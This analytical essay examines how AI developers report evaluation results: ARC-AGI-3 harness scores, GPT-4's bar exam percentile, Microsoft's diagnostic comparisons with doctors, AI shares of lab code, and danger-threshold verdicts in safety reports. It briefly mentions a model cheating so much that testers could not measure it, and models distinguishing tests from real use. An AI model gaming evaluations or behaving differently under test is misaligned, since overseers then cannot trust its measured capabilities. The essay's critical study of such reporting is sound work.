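| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate, which followed its standard method and which nobody could have called false. Instead it put all three estimates in the summary and warned that none of them was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It also judged, based partly on other benchmarks, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. This gave readers only a vague idea of Sol's capabilities, but the evidence didn't support anything more precise.

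METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information.

The news coverage reflected this openness. eWeek's headline was about the scoring rules, and Transformer's was *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Two headlines are a small sample, and cheating is more newsworthy than context management, but they suggest that journalists will report an ambiguity if the summary makes it hard to miss.

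OpenAI needed only to say which conditions produced each of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. METR's warning would not have suited them, because neither score is unreliable in the way METR's estimates were.

### Which figure each reader needed first

A developer who already uses OpenAI's models with both settings on should have seen 99.9% first, because it describes the system she would be running, although success at puzzle games may not predict much about how well that system does her own work. Researchers and officials trying to anticipate future capabilities also have reason to start with the higher figure, as with o3's high-compute score.

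Someone choosing between Astra and Opus 5 needed to see 62.7% beside 30.2%. The ideal comparison would have run each model with its own company's best general-purpose settings, but OpenAI's table didn't include one. Journalists and members of the public, who were the largest group and the least likely to read a footnote, mostly wanted to know how fast AI was improving, so they also needed the lower figure first.

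OpenAI could have reported in one sentence that Astra scored 62.7% under the conditions used for earlier models and 99.9% with the memory settings in OpenAI's own products. It could still have announced both scores as records.

ARC Prize has since changed its rules along these lines. In March it promised an official leaderboard without harnesses. As of late November 2026, its testing policy allows both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, and ARC Prize promises to report the results separately with clear labels. The scoring formula has not changed, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a November paper, still gives 25% as the score for taking twice as many actions as a human.

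The policy also states that no run on the semi-private games can cost more than $10,000, but each of Astra's twelve runs cost more than $17,000. Only ARC Prize has to use the labels, so a developer can still quote 99.9% from one column of the leaderboard and 7.8% from the other.

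## Claims that a model beats lawyers or doctors

Claims that a model outperforms professionals are easy to misread, as was the human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which didn't describe an average player. The model's score may be correct, but readers will misjudge it unless they know which people it was compared with and what those people were allowed to use.

### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

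When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". American law graduates take the bar exam to qualify as lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

The organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for GPT-4's percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure matches a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. Most February candidates have already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Repeat takers tend to score much lower than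 first-time takers, so the median score was about 264 in the February 2019 chart, compared with 282 in the one for July 2018. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 had answered questions from a July exam, so July candidates would have been the more natural comparison.

Half the marks come from multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile on each half against several groups.

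| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

For the last two rows, Martínez assumed that first-time takers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and he estimated its width from New York's pass rate. On that curve, about 62 of every 100 first-time takers score below GPT-4, and about 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who pass, 31 therefore score below GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

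The essay percentiles are less certain. Martínez assumed that anyone who scored below 135 on the essays failed the whole exam, but some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers, so the estimate of the 15th percentile is probably a little too low. GPT-4's essay score of 140, however, may be too high. The researchers who ran the exam marked the essays themselves without the official marking guide, and at first they knew which answers were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers who marked samples blind gave scores at least as high, but they apparently had no official guide or training either. With nine fewer points, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th, because many people score near the middle.

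When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of questions correctly, compared with 75.7% originally. But its score varied with the prompt. It got 70.9% when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Those scores would put it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time takers.

The researchers who ran the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*. But the drop from the 90th percentile to the 68th comes from using the same state's July chart instead of its February one, and doesn't depend on his bell curve.

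OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers was roughly true of February test takers, but among July test takers GPT-4 was in about the top third. Readers reasonably took the claim to be about test takers in general, since OpenAI didn't mention February and described its percentiles as "conservative". They had less reason to conclude that GPT-4 was better than 90% of practising lawyers, because many test takers never become lawyers. They were right that GPT-4 had passed, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and that it had improved enormously on GPT-3.5, which Martínez estimates was at only the 2nd percentile of first-time takers.

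### Microsoft's diagnostic system and 21 doctors

Microsoft's claim that its AI system outperformed doctors depended more on how the doctors had to work than on who they were. The company's June 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), opens by claiming that the system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. King and Nori called this "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

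*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are difficult and instructive, into a diagnostic exercise. A doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. One language model answers from the case file, and another grades the diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, scored 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while 21 doctors averaged 19.9%.

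Seventeen of the doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while MAI-DxO attempted all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set, so this difference didn't favour Microsoft. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or chatbots. They had no time limit, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 12 minutes on each.

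Nori and colleagues imposed these restrictions partly because the original cases are online, so a doctor who searched for the symptoms might have found the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries. They also wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". The risks of searching are a good reason to ban search engines, but they don't explain why a doctor couldn't use a textbook or ask a colleague.

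The second reason fits poorly with the design of MAI-DxO, which prompts a language model to play a panel of five doctors who debate the case. At its most accurate setting, the system ran several panels on each case and used another panel to choose the final answer. Microsoft was therefore comparing a simulated team with individual doctors. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

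Microsoft disclosed most of this. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists, that no patient in the exercise was healthy, and that the results may not apply to everyday illness. King and Nori mention that the doctors worked without colleagues or textbooks, but only near the end of the announcement. Fortune (2025) also reported the restrictions.

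Anyone who read only the opening could reasonably assume that the doctors had worked much as they usually do. The comparison resembles De Winter and Kosolosky's example of a drug trial in which the competing drug's dose was too low, except that Microsoft eventually disclosed the conditions the doctors worked under.

In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticise the restrictions and add that 21 doctors are too few for broad conclusions. The sample size seems a smaller problem than the restrictions. The doctors gave 764 diagnoses between them, and the best scored only 41%, so luck can't explain a gap of 66 points. A larger group under the same restrictions would probably have done about as badly.

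The announcement could also mislead readers about cost. King and Nori wrote that MAI-DxO was more accurate than the doctors and spent less on tests. One setting did both, with 79.9% accuracy and tests costing about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. But at the setting that scored 85.5%, tests cost $7,184 per case. King and Nori explain that users can adjust the system to a budget, but they don't give the cost of the 85.5% setting in the text.

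Readers could also give Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, too much credit. It ran on OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% by itself with a simple prompt, so about nine-tenths of the lead over the doctors came from o3. MAI-DxO did help weaker models more.

### The same comparison with reference books

In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, this time letting doctors use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases and generalist doctors scored 36.1%. Without references, doctors scored about 22%, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft a dezvoltat un AI care pune diagnostice pas cu pas*. The study also included 325 cases of patients admitted from emergency departments, which were less unusual.

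| Cases | What doctors could use | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 | no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | no references | 83.2% | about 22% | 3.8 |
| Journal cases, 2026 | references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | references | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 |

MAI-DxO's accuracy hardly changes from row to row, but its advantage falls from more than four times the doctors' accuracy to less than twice. A ratio is very sensitive to the lower of its two numbers. The 2025 system would have been more than eight times as accurate as doctors who scored 10%, but no system could be twice as accurate as doctors who scored above 50%. Giving both percentages avoids this problem, although readers still need to know what resources the doctors could use.

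MAI-DxO still led by 47 points when doctors had references, so readers in 2025 were right to conclude that it was far better on these cases than a generalist working alone. But any who inferred that an ordinary doctor with ordinary resources would solve only one case in five were wrong.

The new study didn't include the specialists and teams who usually handle complex cases, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. The answer key for the emergency cases may be unreliable. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*. If the unreviewed records have errors at a similar rate, some correct answers by both doctors and MAI-DxO may have been counted as wrong. Most of the system's accuracy again came from the underlying model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó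 casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% on the journal cases, about four points less than with MAI-DxO, and that MAI-DxO added almost nothing on the emergency cases.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compared an AI system with specialists' work. The journal's cases come with a discussion by an invited expert, and the system, CaBot, writes discussions of the same kind. Five doctors read pairs of discussions, one by the expert and one by CaBot, without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly only 26% of the time and rated CaBot's discussions higher on average. This suggests that the AI's advantage isn't only over generalists. But the doctors rated only 22 cases, and they judged the quality of the writing and reasoning rather than counting correct diagnoses.

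All these comparisons also use text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that this puts doctors on the AI's "home turf" and makes claims that AI outperforms them scientifically invalid. Text does put doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally learn a great deal from seeing and examining a patient. But calling the claims invalid goes too far, because a text exercise can show that a model is better at diagnosing patients from written records. That claim becomes misleading only when someone extends it to medicine as a whole.

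### What to report about the people in a comparison

A percentile depends on who is in the comparison group, and a ratio of model to human performance depends on the resources those people could use. A developer therefore needs to describe its human baseline, the human result it compares a model with, as carefully as it describes the model.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what developers should report about a human baseline. The list includes how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. A developer with no human baseline should explain why.

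OpenAI's bar exam claim doesn't meet the first requirement, because readers couldn't tell from it which test takers GPT-4 had beaten. Microsoft's 2025 paper includes most of the listed details, but the first paragraph of its announcement includes almost none. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three reports included some of the recommended details about their tests, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. This finding is about the standard as a whole, not human baselines specifically.

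### Better comparisons in 2026

OpenAI gave doctors much better conditions in April 2026, when it released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinical tasks. The doctors had unlimited time and internet access and answered questions in their own specialties, according to a copy of the paper's abstract on Wizwand. Their written answers scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* mentioned the unlimited time and web access in its headline.

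The scores still don't measure performance in ordinary clinical work. OpenAI built the benchmark and deliberately included extra examples on which its recent models had done poorly. That choice probably made the comparison harder for GPT-5.4 than for the doctors, so it casts more doubt on the exact scores than on the finding that GPT-5.4 outscored them.

An experiment at a Boston hospital came closer to real practice. In a study published in Science on 30 April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the records of 76 emergency patients, whom they had selected at random, according to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The model and two experienced hospital doctors each suggested diagnoses at three stages: on arrival, after a doctor's first assessment, and on admission. Two other doctors then judged the suggestions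 without knowing which came from the model (Fortune, 2026).

This design avoids several of the problems with Microsoft's first study. Random selection means nobody picked the patients for being difficult or instructive, and blind judging prevents the judges from favouring either side. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* disputes another of the study's results but calls the emergency experiment "well-engineered".

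The model's lead was also much smaller. When patients arrived, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors, according to epocrates. Its lead over the better doctor was nine patients. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of that 12-point gap is roughly 8 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Two doctors are also too few to represent the profession.

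The wording of the claim was still a problem. The preprint called the model's abilities "superhuman", a word that Brodeur and colleagues dropped from the title of the published paper. The press release began with the claim that the AI had "outperformed human doctors in emergency room decisions". Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, called this too optimistic in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model gave second opinions based on written records and made no decisions about patients' care.

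Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on patients in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. UA.News reports that patients who consent will use the system alongside their normal treatment, and that researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions.

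## Statements about how much code and research AI does inside the laboratories

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their staff's work AI does. In April 2026, Google announced that AI generated 75% of its new code. In June, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, it announced that Claude was "leading" 26% of its AI research and development. The figures come from internal records, so outsiders can't check them by rerunning a test. They are also easy to misread, because AI's share of the work doesn't show whether the total amount of work has grown.

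### What each percentage counts

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) that 75% of all new code at Google is "now AI-generated and approved by engineers". He didn't say whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, or how it treats a suggestion that an engineer rewrites before accepting it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, but readers can't tell whether Google counted the same way each time. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the company's timeline "pretty impossible to fact-check".

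Anthropic defined its figure more precisely, in a footnote to *When AI builds itself*, as the share of lines merged into its production code that its tracking software can attribute to Claude. The company considers the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's work and because some of the lines not attributed to Claude are in automatically generated files, which no person wrote either. The count leaves out scripts and experimental code, which Anthropic's leaders include when they put Claude's share at 90% or more.

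These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that AI wrote all of one Anthropic engineer's code and, according to a spokesperson, 70% to 90% of the company's. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports an outside count covering repositories from 224 organisations, 179 of them AI developers. It found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for colleagues to review and merge). AI often leaves no trace in a pull request, so 17% is probably too low, but the gap also shows that a percentage means little without a description of what was counted. Anthropic's 80% and Google's 75% may measure different things, so they may not show that Anthropic uses AI slightly more.

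Anthropic's 26% figure, which covers research as well as code, is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude led in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Any such rating depends on how the rater divides up the work. If Claude runs nine experiments and a researcher spends an afternoon choosing them, Claude has led nine of the ten tasks but perhaps much less than nine-tenths of the research, because that choice may have mattered most. The ratings may also be lenient because they come from models assessing another model from the same company.

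### Why a share is not an increase

AI can write most of a company's code without the company producing several times as much as before. Output would grow that much if people still wrote as much code as before and AI's code were added to it. With an AI share of s, the total would then be 1/(1 − s) times its old level, which is four times for Google's 75% and five times for Anthropic's 80%.

But people who use AI usually write less code themselves. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week. It now produces 1,250, of which AI writes 1,000 and people write 250. AI's share is 80%, but the total has risen by only a quarter. The table shows two other teams with the same share.

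| | Lines by people | Lines by AI | AI's share | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | |
| People write as much as before | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80% | five times as much |
| People write a quarter as much | 250 | 1,000 | 80% | up by a quarter |
| People write even less | 150 | 600 | 80% | down by a quarter |

Even the total number of lines of code is only a rough guide to output. If AI writes twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, a team can double its line count without its software doing anything more.

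### Measuring output as well as activity

One software company's records allow a direct comparison between AI's share and the total. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at this mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

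If AI wrote 90% of pull requests and people kept submitting as many of their own as before, the total would have risen tenfold. It rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. At a 90% share, AI would have written roughly 40 of the 44, so developers were submitting far fewer of their own.

Only part of the doubling came from AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, to remove changes that affected everybody, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold increase. Other methods gave smaller effects, some of them not statistically significant. The researchers regard the company as a favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase that could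 be due to chance.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to reach the company's pull request target. But the increase in pull requests left each reviewer with about twice as much work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality but wouldn't reveal slower damage.

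These findings also affect how reassuring readers should find Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers". At the company in the study, people approved about half of all pull requests without any comment. Nothing suggests that Google's engineers comment as rarely, but code counts as "approved" whether an engineer read it carefully or only clicked a button.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how AI tools affected both the amount of code developers wrote and the amount of software they released. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adding together the effects of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they estimated that developers changed 17.3 times as many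 lines of code. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, but the number of releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

The results for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are the most relevant to Anthropic's claims. Developers who adopted it changed nearly 11 times as many lines but made only 29% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. If that work doesn't speed up, extra code waits in a queue. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, so even unlimited code would raise output by only a limited amount.

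App stores show a similar pattern. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain far more work than another. The data come from public projects and leave out software that companies build for internal use, which is much of what an AI laboratory writes. The exact ratio of lines to releases therefore may not apply to Anthropic. Still, it would be surprising if Anthropic had escaped the bottleneck entirely, and the company reports that human review of code has become one.

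### Anthropic's figures for its own pace

Unlike Google, Anthropic published a total. Its article opens with the claim that its engineers "ship 8x as much code per quarter as they did from 2021-2025". Later in the article, the company compares current output with 2024 alone, though output had already begun to rise in 2025. It also explains there that the figure counts lines of merged code.

The two Anthropic figures can be checked against each other. If engineers merge eight times as many lines as in 2024 and up to 20% of those aren't attributed to Claude, the unattributed lines could be as much as 1.6 times everything engineers merged that year. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, since Anthropic describes them as mostly directing and reviewing. Much of the unattributed code is therefore probably Claude's work that the tracking software missed, or automatically generated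 files, as the footnote suggests. Claude's share of the lines may well be above 80%.

A team that produces eight times as much code can make much less than eight times as much progress. Suppose writing code took 40% of a project's time, and AI makes it eight times as fast. Writing code now takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%, so the project takes 65% as long as before. The team can complete about one and a half times as many projects in the same period. Anthropic makes the same general point when it cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

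Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff in March how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was four times as much, but Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, raised the same concern about staff surveys. But it also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

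Of Anthropic's publications, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to addressing the pace of research directly. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of that pace that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with the 26% figure. Even if people still led as much work as before and Claude's work was all additional, a 26% share would mean about 35% more work in total. The finding is also compatible with a large acceleration, since a pace 1.8 times the old one would fall short of doubling. But a reader who took the eightfold increase in code as a measure of research progress would have overestimated the speedup by a factor of more than four.

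Anthropic published another result that readers could take as a measure of research ability, in a chart headed "Can the model pick a better next step than the human?" It used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the earlier part of each session and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time.

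The researchers had gone wrong in every one of these cases, so the result is not the general comparison that the heading suggests. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would win about 42% of the time. Nobody knows how common each kind is, so neither test shows whether Claude's judgement is better overall than a researcher's.

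### The caveats and where they stood

| Claim | Caveat | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Google: AI generates 75% of new code | engineers approve the code | same sentence |
| Anthropic: Claude writes over 80% of merged code | how Anthropic counts lines, and what it misses | footnote |
| Anthropic: engineers ship eight times as much code | "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" | main text, well after the opening |
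| Anthropic: staff estimate four times the output | the true gain was probably somewhat lower | next sentence, with reasons in a footnote |
| Anthropic: Claude's next step was better 64% of the time | the researchers had gone wrong in these cases | just before the figure |
| | Claude won about 20% of the time when they hadn't | footnote |

Pichai made no claim about total output, so readers have little excuse for inferring a fourfold increase from his 75% figure. His next example, a code migration that took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier, could encourage a milder version of that mistake, but he presents it as one "particularly complex" job. The main fault in the 75% figure is that he doesn't define it, so readers can learn very little from it.

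Anthropic's 80% is accurate as far as anyone can tell, and the missing details would mostly make it higher. The eightfold figure is more misleading. Anthropic opens with it as an example of how AI "is already accelerating the development of AI systems", so readers can reasonably take it as a rough measure of that acceleration. The later caveat is unusually frank and corrects this mistake for anyone who reaches it. Readers who stop after the opening will correctly conclude that Anthropic's work has sped up, but they will probably misjudge by how much.

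Some errors came from news coverage. The Decoder's headline put Claude's share at over 90%, using the looser estimate from Anthropic's leaders instead of the measured figure. Anthropic had clearly distinguished the two in a footnote. By De Winter and Kosolosky's rule, outsiders' conclusions don't count against the original, so the mistake is The Decoder's.

In June, Fortune (2026) repeated the claim from Anthropic's opening that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code. If Fortune's readers took this as a measure of progress, Anthropic shares the responsibility, because its opening had encouraged the same reading. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, though a short news story, included the caveat that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

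## Safety reports: statements that a danger threshold has or has not been reached

Safety reports often state whether a model has reached a danger threshold instead of giving a score. A danger threshold is a capability level at which the developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for it before releasing a model. A developer may write that it found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold. Many readers will take this to mean that the model can't do the dangerous thing, which is a much stronger claim. The difference can also matter legally, because California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

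### From a test to a verdict

To decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, a developer defines the threshold, chooses a test that stands in for the real danger, tries to get the model's best performance, sets a pass mark and makes a judgement. If any of these steps is weak, the developer's statement can be true but still lead most readers to a false conclusion.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026 and calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold used to be about helping teams that already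 had experts and moderate resources, but now a model has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

Readers can misunderstand a verdict if they don't know how the threshold is defined. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stated that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The two statements are consistent, since a model can help a team of experts a great deal without replacing any of them. But someone who read only that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold would probably conclude that it gave such teams little help.

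Developers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use exam questions, planning exercises or safe laboratory work as a proxy. They then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) gives several examples of developers doing this badly. Meta tested a model's hacking ability, and when other researchers repeated the tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's tests had not ruled that out. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

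Suppose a developer sets the threshold for a dangerous ability at a test score of 50%, and its model scores 30% because the testing software cuts it off too early. A user with better software could get 60% from the same model. The developer can truthfully write that its tests found no evidence of the dangerous ability, although the model has it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Developers also apply one setting's results to another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing behind each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing could change the risk. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the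 verdict on Pro depends on whether OpenAI guessed correctly where the extra computing matters.

Some developers publish the score they use as a threshold. On its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems its staff had solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Readers can disagree with that figure, but they can see how far below it the model scored.

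Even when a test has a pass mark, the developer has to weigh all its evidence. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, though Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show that it falls short of a danger threshold, so the verdict depends more on opinion.

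### A trial of novices in a laboratory

Developers' written tests can't show whether a model would help an inexperienced person do practical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which made up a core sequence. The researchers designed the tasks to be safe, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters can't explain the results.

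Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times as high. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

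Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

A negative result from such a trial should reassure readers very little. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds and that they make no difference. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling will miss it 64% of the time. If the models make no difference, the trial will find no significant difference at least 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a reader who learns only that there was no significant difference should still think there is about a 40% chance (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95)) that the models double the odds. If the trial had been large enough to detect a doubling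 90% of the time, the same result would have lowered her estimate to about 10%.

After seeing that so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran an extra analysis that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI models made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that the models helped at 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

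Someone could summarise this trial accurately in either of these ways:

In the largest trial of its kind, 5.2% of novices with leading AI models completed a core laboratory sequence, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

> Novices with leading AI models had higher success rates than novices without them on four of five laboratory tasks, and were ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely.

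The trial shows neither that AI models are useless to a novice in a laboratory nor that they are already a considerable help, but a reader would probably conclude the former from the first summary and the latter from the second.

The second summary resembles spin in medical research, which readers learn to correct for by checking the primary outcome (in this trial, the core sequence). That habit would lead them to the first summary, which an AI developer would prefer because finding no effect in a safety test is good news. A primary outcome protects readers from selective reporting, but the trial may still be too small to detect an effect.

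A fair summary would be only a little longer:

Four of 77 novices using mid-2025 AI models completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 using only the internet. So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds. A later analysis of all five tasks suggested that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial did not test newer models or more skilled users.

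It gives the planned result first, with counts that show how small the numbers are. It also states what the trial could have missed and identifies the 1.4 as a later estimate. Hong and colleagues' abstract comes close. Its conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is a little too firm for an interval that reaches 2.62, but it also gives the later estimate and its interval.

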